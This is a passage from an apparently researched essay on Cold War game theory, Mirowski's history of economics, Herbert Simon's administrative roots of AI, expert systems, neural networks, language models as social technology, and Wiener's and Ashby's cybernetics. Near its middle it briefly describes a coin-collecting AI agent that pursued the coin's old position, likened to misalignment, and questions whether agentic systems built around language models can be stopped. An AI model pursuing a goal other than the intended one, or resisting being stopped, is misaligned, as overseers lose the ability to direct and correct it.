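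The rule also limits only the average loss. If both sides play it, the defender loses nothing four times in nine, 2 units four times in nine, and 4 units once in nine. Someone who plays every week can accept that. But a nuclear war happens at most once or twice, and a general who loses 4 units can't make up for it later.

### Nash, and the road not taken

*Machine Dreams* casts John Nash, the mathematician whose ideas are now used throughout economics, as its villain. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy as long as the others keep theirs. The pair of probabilities above is a Nash equilibrium, so Nash and von Neumann agree on zero-sum games. They disagree on games where the players' interests partly overlap, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each decide, without consulting, whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does,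 so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess, even though both would do better if both stayed silent.

Von Neumann was more interested in players who cooperate and share the proceeds, and he rejected Nash's equilibrium as a reasonable solution. Paul Ormerod's review for Times Higher Education, *These agents aren't rational* (2003), repeats the story that von Neumann first responded to it by saying, "That's trivial, you know, it's just a fixed point theorem." Mirowski calls Nash's idea "terminal paranoia" and connects it with Nash's later mental illness. David Gordon, in the Mises Review's *Games Economists Play* (2002), couldn't follow this reasoning, and it is a poor argument, because Nash's illness has no bearing on whether his theorem is true.

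The evidence from RAND is a better argument. Researchers there offered secretaries a choice between a fixed cash prize and a larger sum to be shared with a colleague. Ormerod reports that the secretaries almost never arrived at Nash's solution and instead divided the money by what seemed fair. In 1950 an economist and a mathematician played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other and reached the equilibrium in less than a quarter of them, though they could hardly have misunderstood the game.

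Von Neumann's third stage also departs from Nash in how it treats strategies. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan, made in advance, for what to do in every possible situation, and the theorist assumes that the players can survey all such plans. If the defender may receive any of 50 different warnings before choosing between two sites, the number of possible plans is 2 to the power of 50, or more than a quadrillion. Automata theory drops the assumption that players can survey them all. It treats a strategy as a stored program, so the theorist has to ask how much memory it needs, how long it runs and what happens when it interacts with another program.

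A defender that always guards the site hit last needs to remember only one fact. An attacker who alternates between north and south will beat it every time, doing an average of 3 units of damage instead of 4/3, and he too needs to remember only his own last strike. Questions about what one limited machine can do against another hardly arise if both players are assumed to be perfectly rational. According to Healy, Mirowski thinks that von Neumann had the right approach and that economists then wrote him out of their history in favor of Nash.

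### What economists took and what they refused

Much of this refusal happened at the Cowles Commission, a research group that the businessman Alfred Cowles founded in Colorado Springs in 1932. It moved to Chicago in 1939 and later to Yale, after a bitter quarrel with Milton Friedman and his colleagues. RAND was one of its funders. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, reviewing *Machine Dreams* in the London Review of Books, writes that von Neumann kept in touch with the commission because he had to change trains in Chicago on his way between Princeton and Los Alamos. Several of the commission's members hoped to show that planners could match the efficiency of a free market.

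The group's great achievement was Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu's proof that a competitive economy, as they modelled it, must have a general equilibrium. This is a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. The proof doesn't show how anyone could find those prices, so Mirowski describes the Cowles market as "a computer sans commitment to any computational architecture". He likewise reads Arrow's theorem about voting as a claim that democracy is an inferior computer. In his view, the economists accepted von Neumann's advanced mathematics and the idea that an economy processes information, but refused to ask whether any machine could do the processing.

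In this history, "machine agency" means describing choice or action as a procedure, so that one description fits a person, a program or a whole market. Nobody builds a machine with desires of its own. Mirowski's favorite example is a simulation by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, in which the traders were programs that quoted random prices within a simple budget limit. The simulated market did as well on average as one made up of business students, so any intelligence lay in the rules of the market.

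Mirowski likes this result. He wants economists to treat markets as machines and to leave human beings "all the privileges of consciousness", and he objects when they treat people as machines too. He sees two parts to the danger. The first is that economists present their field as the science of free individual choice, yet their models reduce the individual to a list of preferences and a procedure for maximizing them. The second is whom the science served. Research on how to run a hierarchy became a theory of free people trading, and Healy found the book persuasive on how often a paper began as a military problem of budgeting, supply or strategy and reached the journals with no mention of it.

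The harm here is mostly to a way of thinking. MacKenzie argues that it can also affect people's lives, because economic theories can help bring about the world they describe. For example, traders used the 1973 formula for pricing options to find discrepancies, which moved market prices closer to the formula. The theories may also change people. In a 1981 experiment, players could put tokens into a common pool, which was best for the group, or keep them in a private account, which was best for each player. Most groups put about 40 percent into the pool, but graduate students in economics came closest to the prediction that players would act selfishly. MacKenzie treats this result cautiously, since selfish students may simply prefer economics.

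### Rules without judgment

Researchers in other fields at RAND also thought this way. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues (2013) follow the same ideal through psychology, political science and strategy, discussing figures such as Herbert Simon and Herman Kahn. They call it Cold War rationality, the idea that reason is a set of formal rules that give the best answer and that a machine could in principle apply. Earlier thinkers had built calculating machines without concluding that calculation could replace judgment. According to van Dongen's essay review, *The historical contingency of rationality* (2014), the book's main achievement is to show that people came to accept this conclusion for historical reasons, not because it was obviously correct.

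The oddest case is the Harvard social psychologist Robert Freed Bales, who put three or four people in a room full of recording devices while an observer sorted everything they did into twelve categories, such as "Agrees", "Shows Tension" and "Shows Antagonism". Bales believed that the categories covered every possibility and that all small groups pass through the same phases, from orientation through evaluation to control. The Air Force paid him to work at RAND on standardizing the way it processed information. He thought his scheme also described air defense, so crews at a SAGE direction center would go through the same process as a committee when they watched the sky, identified a track and decided on a response.

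Van Dongen sees a more serious danger in American game theorists' assumption that Soviet leaders would reason by the same rules, although Soviet thinkers hardly shared this ideal. In the game of the two sites this mistake would do no harm, because the die holds the expected damage to 4/3 however well the attacker reasons. But deterrence isn't zero-sum, since both sides lose in a nuclear war, and a threat works only if the enemy interprets it as intended. Game theory's safest result therefore didn't apply to deterrence, the case that the theory's sponsors cared about most.

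The consensus broke up in the 1980s. Psychologists had for years been recording ways in which people depart from the rules, but had treated them as errors to correct. Van Dongen complains that the book explains this decline much better than the rise. Game theory was of very little practical use in deciding what to do, yet people expected a great deal of it. He suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the powerful liked the conclusions. The physicist Niels Bohr argued for openness about nuclear weapons and lost his access to government, while von Neumann recommended long-range missiles and received a medal from Eisenhower, though neither could prove his case. Van Dongen concedes that the same style of reasoning also produced dissent later.

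### Did the money shape the theory?

Reviewers of *Machine Dreams* mostly accepted its institutional history. Healy thought this part of Mirowski's book was well supported, though perhaps the least original, and stressed that Mirowski alleges no conspiracy. Samuels (2002) called the book "a theory of the entire postwar period". Samuels had a personal connection to Mirowski, who names him as a formative teacher in an interview with Hands (2025) for *JHET Interviews*.

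It is much less clear that military funding explains the content of the theories, partly because the dates fit poorly. Von Neumann published his first paper on games long before RAND existed, and game theory spread through the core of economics teaching only after 1980, as Mirowski himself writes in *John von Neumann and the Cyborg Incursion into Economics*, a chapter of the book. Paul Erickson's separate history, *The World the Game Theorists Made*, covers the poorly understood decades in between. In *Nominal Science without Data*, Vahrenkamp (2018) agrees that the mathematics departments of military agencies supported game theory and operations research, but he gives mathematicians the leading role and dismisses the applications as decoration. If he is right, it is very unlikely that the military dictated the theorems, because it got so little use out of them.

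The military also funded both approaches. It supported Cowles as well as the computers and weapons work among which von Neumann developed his ideas about automata. Military funding can therefore explain why this kind of mathematics flourished in America, but not why economists chose Nash and Debreu over automata. According to Gordon, Mirowski's explanation for Nash is that his equilibrium suited the war games at RAND. This is plausible, although RAND's own experiments gave the sponsors a good reason to drop it. In a 2001 conversation published by Mallorquín (2002) as *Presentando a Philip E. Mirowski*, Mirowski put more weight on imitation. He said that American economics follows the natural sciences closely and recruits engineers and physicists, who recognize the tricks in its models and don't mind using them out of context. Imitation explains the taste for abstract mathematics better than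 funding does.

Gordon's simpler objection was that he saw no evidence that von Neumann ever wanted the study of automata to replace economics, or told economists so. Mirowski claims that von Neumann consistently meant the theory to help explain social institutions, but he presents the shift from games to automata as an inference, "the best way of making sense of the evidence". Gordon wrote for an institute devoted to a rival school of economics, but his objection still stands, because the book's story of a lost alternative depends on von Neumann having offered one.

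Mirowski's sharpest technical dispute was with the game theorist Ken Binmore, in a 2004 journal symposium that Vienneau (2007) quotes in *Binmore and Mirowski Going at It Hammer and Tongs*. Mirowski had objected that no general procedure can compute an exact equilibrium of the Cowles kind. Herbert Scarf had found an algorithm for approximate ones, but values that nearly satisfy the equations may be far from a true solution. Binmore answered that the equilibria of physics aren't computable either, yet physicists use them very successfully because a model only has to approximate the world. He argued that if real markets behave more like Scarf's algorithm than like the theory, economists should adjust the theory.

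Binmore is right about models in general, since an engineer can use calculus without believing that a bridge solves equations. But with this defense he gives up the stronger claim that a market or a person actually works out the equilibrium, which is the claim Mirowski was attacking. Anyone who praises the market as an information processor needs to explain how it processes information.

MacKenzie questioned the book's overall design. Historians try to avoid telling the past as a march towards present wisdom, and he thought *Machine Dreams* sometimes made the similar mistake of telling it as a march towards present error. Mirowski also did no systematic interviews, although many of his subjects were alive. MacKenzie checked the part he knew best, on Herbert Simon, and found that Mirowski's strong opinions hadn't substantially damaged the history.

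### From markets to neural networks

Mirowski's later work with Edward Nik-Khah is more about markets than AI. In *The Knowledge We Have Lost in Information* (2017), they trace how economists gradually gave up the self-aware individual and began to design markets as information processors. According to URPE, an association of radical economists in which Mirowski was active as a student, the most prominent result was the auction of radio frequencies. The economist Friedrich Hayek figures prominently in this history because he argued in the 1940s that only a market could process knowledge scattered among millions of people. In this later history, people don't even compute very well, and they supply only a little of the information that the market processes.

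Halpern (2025), in *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this history to neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network called the perceptron in the 1950s, credited both Hayek and the psychologist Donald Hebb with ideas behind it. In his network, as in Hayek's market, no single unit understands the problem, and the answer comes from the pattern of connections among many. Halpern overstates the link between Hayek and Hebb when she writes that Hayek took his idea of the market's intelligence directly from Hebb, since the essay she quotes dates from 1945 and Hebb's book from 1949. Hayek's influence on Rosenblatt is better documented, and it means that neural networks came partly from an economist's ideas. Halpern's worry about these networks is close to Mirowski's about markets, that people come to trust a system that draws on everyone's judgments without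 anyone having to understand the result.

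## Was early AI a science of administration?

Herbert Simon asked how anyone could compute the best choice, a question the economists of the Cowles Commission never asked, and concluded that people mostly can't. He reached that conclusion by studying offices, before he had anything to do with computers. Simon trained as a political scientist, spent the 1940s trying to found a science of public administration, and by 1956 was one of the founders of AI. Several historians and critics think his work on AI continued his work on administration, and that AI has kept the practices of office administration ever since. The evidence for this is good for Simon, weaker for his fellow founders, and weaker still for machines that learn from data.

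### From the office to the computer

Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) grew out of a dissertation he finished in 1942. The book went through four editions in fifty years, according to Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019). Simon treats an organization as a system for making decisions, in which hardly anyone decides from scratch. A clerk who grants a building permit takes as given the zoning map, the fee schedule and the department's instructions, and only has to work out what follows from them. Simon called these decision premises. A manager who sets the premises can steer thousands of decisions without seeing any of them.

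Simon thought offices had to work like this because people know little and calculate slowly, a condition he called bounded rationality. They can't compare every option, so they "satisfice", his word for settling on something good enough. Someone selling a house might fix an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Organizations help by dividing large problems into pieces that people can handle. In *What Simon Says*, Heukelom (2006) takes this to be Simon's central theme and writes that Simon was mainly interested in hierarchies "such as the business firm and the computer".

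Herbert Simon came to see the computer, the organization and the mind as "species of the genus information processor", a phrase central to Heyck's *Defining the Computer* (2008). Heyck adds that Simon saw all three as both organisms and bureaucracies. Heyck's 2005 biography of Simon, published under the name Hunter Crowther-Heyck, presents Simon's achievement as joining the sciences of choice to the sciences of control. Economics, a science of choice, starts from a person picking among options, while the sciences of control study how groups and institutions shape what people do. An organization that sets the premises of its members' choices falls under both headings, and so does a programmed computer.

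Pamela McCorduck writes in the "Herbert Simon" chapter of her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, that by 1954 Simon had decided the best way to understand human decisions was to simulate them. He had met his partner in this work, Allen Newell, at RAND. Penn (2023) points out in *Animo nullius* that the laboratory there was one of the first in the world to run experiments in management science, and that the organization that grew out of it wrote software for SAGE. In 1955 and 1956 Simon, Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw designed the Logic Theory Machine, usually called the Logic Theorist. It proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Since there are far too many possible proofs to try them all, the program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to pick promising steps and stopped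 when it had a proof, which is a form of satisficing. Penn traces two of its main devices, decision premises and means–ends analysis, to *Administrative Behavior*.

Simon and Newell were open about this ancestry. In a 1957 lecture to operations researchers, now better known for its forecasts, they chose Charles Babbage as the profession's patron saint because he had improved manufacturing as well as designed a computer. They credited the original idea of the computer to Adam Smith, the theorist of the division of labor. They disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and for some years preferred "complex information processing". Psychologists had more trouble with Simon's view that a computer program could be a psychological theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recall that he provoked many people by equating them with machines.

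### Means–ends analysis

The same three men followed the Logic Theorist in 1957 with the General Problem Solver, whose central method was means–ends analysis. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer both hostile to this kind of AI, define the method fairly in a paper reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995). The program compares a description of the present situation with a description of the goal and takes any available action that brings the two closer. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new, smaller goal. The table compares a household problem with an office's handling of a pension claim.

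| Step | A lamp that doesn't work | A pension claim |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal | The lamp gives light | The claim is ready to pay |
| Find the difference | The bulb has burned out | The file has no proof of age |
| Choose an action that reduces it | Fit a new bulb | Write to the claimant for a birth certificate |
| Turn any obstacle into a new goal | There is no spare bulb, so buy one | The address is out of date, so trace the new one |
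| Repeat until no difference is left | Fit the bulb and try the switch | File the certificate and check the claim again |

An office could carry out the method in the right-hand column using printed forms. The method needs a list of possible differences, a list of actions, and a table showing which action reduces which difference. Somebody has to write all three beforehand, much as with pension regulations.

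The method can fail even when the lists are complete. Newell and Simon showed how a computer could solve an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river. The boat holds two people, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. Somebody always has to row the boat back, but after the fifth crossing, with four people safely over, two of them have to go back, one of each kind, which undoes the progress made by the fifth crossing. A program that only moved towards the goal would get stuck here, so a solver must sometimes try steps that look wrong.

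A more serious limit is that the program takes its goal as given. Simon knew that real officials often can't. A textbook he wrote with two colleagues discusses the Work Projects Administration, a New Deal agency that had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. The textbook concludes that the hierarchy of means and ends is "seldom an integrated, completely connected chain". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi quote the passage in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. So the General Problem Solver mechanized only part of what Simon knew about administration, the part that begins after the arguments about goals are over.

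### Patrons and property

Penn extends the argument from Simon to the whole field, partly by tracing its funding. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI its name asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and got $7,500. The official who approved the grant urged them to invite psychologists, to keep the group from "speculating too wildly" about the brain, but none took part. Most of the core participants came from MIT, IBM, Bell Laboratories or RAND, and several of these employers paid their salaries while they attended. John McCarthy, the workshop's chief organizer, first tried to program a computer in 1955, the year IBM invited him for the summer.

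These connections help explain why AI gained laboratories, students and large budgets within a decade, but they explain less about its ideas. McCarthy was a mathematician, and even Newell and Simon traced their theory of symbols to logicians such as Gottlob Frege and Russell. Penn does describe the Logic Theorist as a product of both symbolic logic and administrative theory. But he also writes that *Administrative Behavior* assumed an organization with a single unchanging motive, to maximize profit. That would be an odd assumption for Simon, who studied public administration and denied that people maximize.

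Penn sees the danger as seizure. European empires used the doctrine of *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, to take land from the people who lived on it. Penn coins *animo nullius*, "no persons' mind", for what he considers a similar move by technology companies, which collect what people have written, drawn and photographed and describe the result as a machine that has learned as a brain does. If a court accepts this description, it may treat the product as a new creation rather than a copy of other people's property. Penn's history of the brain metaphor is useful here because he shows that researchers put "learning" in quotation marks until the late 1950s. But who should own the data is a separate question, which would be just as pressing if AI had come entirely from neurology.

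### Government by machine

Jon Agar's *The Government Machine* (2003) makes a related argument about Britain, and about computers in general. Victorian reformers divided the civil service into a small class of officials who exercised judgment and a much larger class of clerks who did "mechanical" work by rule. People came to speak of the whole service as a machine. It was general-purpose, because the same clerks could handle pensions or shipping if given new instructions, as a computer can if given a new program. In Agar's view, the computer mechanized an arrangement that already existed among people. In a passage that Penn quotes, Agar writes that major events in information technology often involved attempts "to capture, reform, or redirect governmental action".

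The danger in this history is a state that can register, sort and cross-check its citizens ever more thoroughly, through technical changes that few voters notice. The Economist's *AI thinks like a corporation* likewise dates the alliance between statistics and state control back hundreds of years. Computers do resemble clerks, and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation started from a person following rules with pencil and paper. But this argument would make every program a small bureaucracy, including payroll software, so it can't show that AI has any special connection with administration.

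In a 1987 talk quoted in Boston Review, Terry Winograd, who had written SHRDLU, said that AI's techniques "are to the mind what bureaucracy is to human social interaction". Bureaucracies gain speed and consistency by replacing judgment with rules and categories, but they lose the ability to notice what the categories leave out. Winograd was mainly criticizing expert systems, which use "if–then" rules. Under one such rule, if a sulfate test is positive, the spilled material is sulfuric acid. Whoever wrote it may not have thought of rain coming through the roof or a mislabeled bottle. Words can also be ambiguous. A doctor who asks a nurse whether a patient is eating may mean at this moment, anything in the past day, or by mouth since the operation. The nurse usually knows which. A program has a symbol for "eating", and the rules containing it work together only if everyone who writes them means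 the same thing by it.

Adding more rules helped less than programmers hoped. A medical program called CADUCEUS had about 6,500 rules after fifteen years of work, and by one report it correctly diagnosed only 75 percent of its carefully chosen test cases. Winograd was most worried about nuclear plants, air traffic control and weapons. If a program replaces a reactor operator who might fall asleep, the plant may instead fail because a programmer never imagined a fault occurring during a test of the emergency system. People would meanwhile feel safer than before, and in a talk that Informatica reprinted in full, Winograd warned of such "dangerous illusions of safety and security." His account of this danger from command is unusually concrete because he identifies the step at which it enters.

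Terry Winograd's own alternative was still partly a tool of office administration. He and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, designed the Coordinator, a program in which employees were asked to label each message to a colleague as a request, a promise or an order. Critics complained that it strengthened the hierarchy.

### The Management Age, and computing without the Cold War

The 2023 issue of BJHS Themes, a history of science journal, makes the largest claim of this kind. *An introduction to the history of AI* proposes that the Information Age, from the 1950s on, is a late part of a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, when the verb "manage" entered English. The articles range from colonial statistics in India to a system in Argentina for predicting teenage pregnancy. In the editors' view, AI has concentrated power in all these places, usually at the expense of people who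 had little of it.

Some of these cases are convincing individually, but the Management Age is too broad as a thesis about AI. It covers five centuries and several continents, including research on cattle carcasses, and it's hard to think of a large technical project it would exclude. Because it fits the railways and the census equally well, it is of little use for identifying what is new in AI.

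In a 2024 essay for Boston Review, Evgeny Morozov asks what computing might have become without the Cold War. He blames what he calls the Efficiency Lobby, the corporations, funding agencies and armed forces that wanted faster work and tighter control. They got machines for reaching fixed goals, and intelligence came to mean the pursuit of a goal. Morozov's alternative comes from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm contrasted design, in which a person starts with a purpose and looks for materials, with what a Stone Age stroller does on noticing a stone that would make a good spearhead. The stroller gets the idea for the project from the stone, and may get another idea if the spearhead goes wrong. Morozov wants computers that help people discover goals in this way. His best example is the Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky, who around 1970 proposed using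 computer models to show citizens what different styles of national development would require and lead to, so they could choose among them.

Japan offers a partial test of whether AI would have looked different without the Pentagon. Its Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, was the first large national AI program free of military influence and corporate profit motives, according to a history by Colin Garvey that Penn cites. Its engineers built machines for logical inference, one of the most rule-bound forms of AI. The test is imperfect because they knew the American work well, but it suggests that rule-following AI also attracted people who didn't answer to the military. Morozov's proposal doesn't depend on this history, since Varsavsky's idea would be worth trying even if the Cold War had nothing to do with its neglect.

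### Machines that make their own categories

Everything Winograd said about rules applies to programs that people write. A neural network has no table of differences and actions. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed the perceptron, thought intelligent behavior would be too hard to specify in advance, and preferred to build a system that could develop it from examples.

In such a system, administration shifts to the people who decide what the task is, which examples count and what to treat as an error. Harry Law's article in the BJHS issue describes how researchers at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s and 1990s trained networks to read handwritten numerals. By controlling which samples counted as handwriting and how the tests worked, they could present favorable error rates. This method is familiar to officials who have had to meet targets, and it supports the editors' view that managerial habits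 exist on both sides of the technical divide.

The bureaucratic comparison fails at supervision, because a network has no manual in which a supervisor could point to the broken rule. When a network trained on examples of some category gives an unexpected answer, its designers may say it has failed to generalize. The Dreyfuses wrote in 1988 that one could equally well say the network had been following a different definition all along, and the answer had only now made this apparent. The coin-collecting agent that ran to the coin's old position behaved this way. Nobody knows which rule the machine has adopted, and that problem is much closer to misalignment than to the overly rigid rule-following that worried critics of bureaucracy.

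Aaron Mendon-Plasek's history of early machine learning, in the same BJHS issue, offers the best counterexample to the administrative thesis. He studies three cases of researchers in the early 1950s who wanted machines to handle unexpected or contradictory data by producing interpretations that might "complement, surprise or challenge" human ones. They valued such machines for being subjective and creative. A computer that formed its own categories might show people new ways of dividing up the world, whereas an office is supposed to apply existing categories. This research also had military and economic support, so although three cases can't overturn a general account, they show that the same patrons could fund a very different idea of what a machine was for.

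The freedom to invent categories can also serve administrators. Crooked Timber's *The Whirlpool of the Artificial* (2024) describes an "inductive bureaucracy", in which machines rather than officials derive categories from streams of data. A legislature can debate and change the definition of "disabled" in a benefits law, but this is much harder to do with a category that has no name and exists only as a pattern in a model. Elections therefore no longer do much to regulate the bureaucracy. The researchers of the 1950s hoped machines would surprise their users, but in such a bureaucracy the surprise may be that someone's benefits have stopped.

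### Language models as a social technology

Morozov concedes that large language models resemble markets more than bureaucracies, since their output depends on changing data rather than fixed protocols. Farrell and Shalizi, a political scientist and a statistician, think the models belong with both. They start, as Simon did, from the idea that people have limited powers of reasoning and need institutions to simplify a complicated world. A price reduces everything about a product to one number, and a census reduces a population to boxes on a form. Farrell and Shalizi call such simplifications coarse-grainings, and see a language model as a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text. A user who types a question is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote that text, much as a shopper deals with distant farmers through a price. They use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganizing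 relations among people.

Every coarse-graining discards information, and some people can get rich from what is discarded. In nineteenth-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar quarrels over AI, with the added difficulty that nobody can say exactly what information a model has discarded. Statistical models generally gain accuracy on common cases by losing some on rare ones. A human official may learn from a strange case what a policy is for, whereas an algorithm may put the case in the nearest familiar class with great confidence.

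Farrell and Shalizi therefore reject the idea that a sufficiently capable AI could replace the civil service and carry out a leader's orders without distortion. An agency like the Work Projects Administration has to weigh aims that share no common measure, and no optimizer can decide how to weigh them. Relying on AI may also leave leaders less informed. In Maoist China, officials exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. If ministers rely on a model's summaries, their subordinates have a strong incentive to write documents that skew those summaries. Farrell and Shalizi are persuasive about institutions, but less so when they assert that neither current models nor their near successors will weigh competing aims more reliably than groups of people do. That is a forecast about capability, which the history of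 bureaucracy can't establish.

Farrell and Shalizi's best-known claim, which they first made with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, is that it is a "category error" to regard large models as early versions of agents with their own motives. Markets and bureaucracies have no intentions either, they argue, although people constantly talk as if they did. This is a good warning against reading a personality into a text generator, but the two categories can overlap. The General Problem Solver had no motives, yet it worked towards goals using a comparison, a table of actions and a loop. Developers now routinely put language models inside such loops. The model is still a summary of other people's writing, but the system around it selects actions, checks the results and tries again. Whether anyone can stop that system depends on what it can do rather than on which category it belongs to.

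## Was cybernetics about domination or about coping with complexity?

The General Problem Solver's loop was a kind of feedback, the central idea of cybernetics, and historians disagree about what kind of science cybernetics was. Peter Galison's essay "The Ontology of the Enemy" (1994) describes a science of war, later extended to everybody, that began with the effort to shoot down a pilot whom nobody on the ground could see or question. Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) describes a modest way of living with uncertainty, developed by British thinkers who built devices that could get by without understanding their surroundings. Galison and Pickering studied different people, which explains much of their disagreement but not all of it, because the field's best-known theorem supports both readings.

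### Wiener's predictor

Wiener's first predictor extended a plane's recent path smoothly into the future. It did well while the plane flew straight but overshot wildly whenever the plane changed course, and any adjustment that steadied it made it less accurate. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report to the government, explains how he looked for the best compromise. He measured error by the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions because he knew how to minimize it. He admitted that this was a poor measure for a gunner. A shell that bursts 100 yards from the plane is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, but squaring makes the second miss count about 300 times as much.

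Wiener's improved method was statistical. He used the record of a flight to calculate how closely the plane's motion at one moment was related to its motion one second later, two seconds later and so on. He then used these figures, called autocorrelations, to work out how much weight to give each of the plane's last eleven positions, taken a second apart, when estimating where it would be in twenty seconds. The simple alternative was to extend a straight line through the plane's position ten seconds earlier and its present position. If the plane had covered 1,000 yards in those ten seconds, the gunner would aim 2,000 yards ahead.

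Wiener and his engineer, Julian Bigelow, first tried the statistical method in a laboratory at MIT. A spot of light moved across the wall, and a person tried to follow it with a second spot. Nobody could follow accurately, because Bigelow had made the control misleading to the touch and it set the second spot's speed instead of its position. But people's errors had a pattern, and a circuit adjusted to earlier runs could predict their movements fairly well. Officials came to see it in July 1942. Mindell reports in his doctoral thesis, *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), that the mathematician George Stibitz felt the machine was reading his mind. Warren Weaver, who ran the government's research on aiming guns, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

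Wiener and Bigelow then toured military bases looking for data, with so little preparation that Weaver filed a note about them under "innocents abroad". They came back with the records of two flights at Camp Davis, an Army base in North Carolina. Wiener calculated on paper how many predictions would have put a shell within 40 yards of the plane. In this last test he used the statistics to correct the sideways errors of a straight-line prediction.

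| Method | Flight 303 (curved) | Flight 304 (straighter) | Total hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from a fixed starting point | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Straight line through the last ten seconds | 22 | 55 | 77 |
| Statistical correction | 23 | 49 | 72 |

Overall, the elaborate method did slightly worse than using a ruler. Wiener could find statistics that improved the score on either flight, but none that improved it on both. He reported that his methods had led to no practical improvement, and in January 1943 Weaver's division ended the project, which had cost just over $30,000.

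Wiener also gave up on the most interesting case, the pilot who was deliberately dodging. He told Weaver that at 10,000 feet or higher, such a pilot would change course too much before a shell arrived for any prediction to be worth making. That mostly left pilots who were trying to fly straight but couldn't quite do so in bumpy air.

### The enemy as a black box

Galison asks what sort of enemy Wiener had in mind. Americans often pictured the Japanese as subhuman, and bomber crews hardly needed to picture the people in a city miles below them. Wiener's enemy, by contrast, was a cold, rational opponent who had merged with his aircraft. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the cause might be the pilot, a design fault or the wind, and the gunner didn't need to know which. Radar engineers called such a thing a "black box", a device known only by its inputs and outputs.

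Wiener later described the gunner on his own side in the same way, as a component with a reaction time. In 1944 he offered to reduce supposedly mental abilities to circuits, and the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring gave him a list of 14. By 1950 Wiener was insisting that people, as objects of scientific study, were no different from machines. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that Wiener's definition of purpose excluded almost nothing, since even a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would qualify. Wiener replied that he was willing to call a crooked roulette wheel purposeful, though only passively so, unlike a guided missile.

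Galison thinks a picture of the enemy had been extended to everyone. He sees the same pattern in the officials who walked through the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and began to ask what such a bomb would do to Pittsburgh. American planners then learned to map their own cities as targets and to spread out housing and factories.

It is harder to say how much an idea keeps of its origins. In the 1994 essay, Galison described the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices as "indissolubly tied to their genealogy". He and Najafi discussed a weaker version in the 2003 interview. Galison said that nobody takes on the Nazi system by putting on a life jacket, although the Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps. But he thought that people who adopt cybernetics as a philosophy take on more of its military past than they may realize. This weaker version is easier to believe, and it requires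 judging each borrower separately. Galison pointed out that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used feedback to think about society, wasn't trying to kill anyone with torpedoes.

Mindell raises a different objection, that Galison's account centers too much on Wiener. In May 1941 the engineer Harold Hazen wrote to Weaver that they should study "the human being as a servo", or servomechanism, a self-correcting device. Psychologists under government contract were soon measuring how gunners performed after exercise, loud bells and electric shocks. Wiener did not mention the human operator as part of the feedback loop until the spring of 1942. So engineers already saw their own men as the error-prone machine parts that Edwards describes, for reasons that had little to do with the enemy. The idea was still military, but its origin was closer to factory management than to hostility.

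Wiener's report also weakens the part of the story about the enemy. His best predictions concerned turbulence and clumsiness, and the planes in his final test flew over an American base. The anti-aircraft system that did succeed combined a gun director from Bell Laboratories with a new radar and a new fuse, and it was most successful against the V-1 flying bomb. From mid-July to the end of August 1944, the automated guns shot down 1,286 V-1s, 34 percent of the attack. The V-1 suited the guns because it flew straight and level, and no one had to guess a pilot's intentions.

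Galison's account is strongest on how Wiener moved from studying the pilot to a theory of purpose. Mindell objects to the account but supplies some evidence for it. Wiener, Bigelow and a physiologist published the theory in 1943 in philosophical and biological terms, presenting it to readers as civilian science. Mindell attributes this partly to military secrecy, which kept them from describing the military work.

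### The homeostat

The history of British cybernetics starts in mental hospitals. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, went to work at St Andrew's in 1936 as pathologist, bacteriologist and biochemist, according to ashby.info. Within two years, his superintendent reported that he had begun to study how the nervous system is organized. Ashby and the neurophysiologist Grey Walter thought of the brain mainly as an organ for doing things. Pickering (2008), in *Brains, selves and spirituality in the history of cybernetics*, explains that they thought the human brain differed from an animal's only in details such as the number of neurons. Both men built models of how the brain acts. Walter's were small wheeled robots, called tortoises, that steered towards a light and felt their way around obstacles.

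Ashby's machine, the homeostat, consisted of four identical boxes, each with a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side. Each box sent current to the others, so when one magnet moved, it pushed the rest. With some settings of the connections, all four magnets returned to the middle after a knock, but with others they swung to one end and stayed there. Ashby gave each box a switch with 25 positions, whose values he took from a published table of random numbers. Strix Research, retelling Ashby's account, gives 25 to the fourth power, or 390,625, possible combinations.

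The machine then adapted as follows:

1. Someone disturbs it, for instance by pushing a magnet or reversing a wire.
2. If the magnets settle in the middle again, the switches stay where they are.
3. If a magnet strays past a fixed limit, its switch steps to the next position, which changes the connections at random.
4. The machine repeats this until every magnet stays within its limit.

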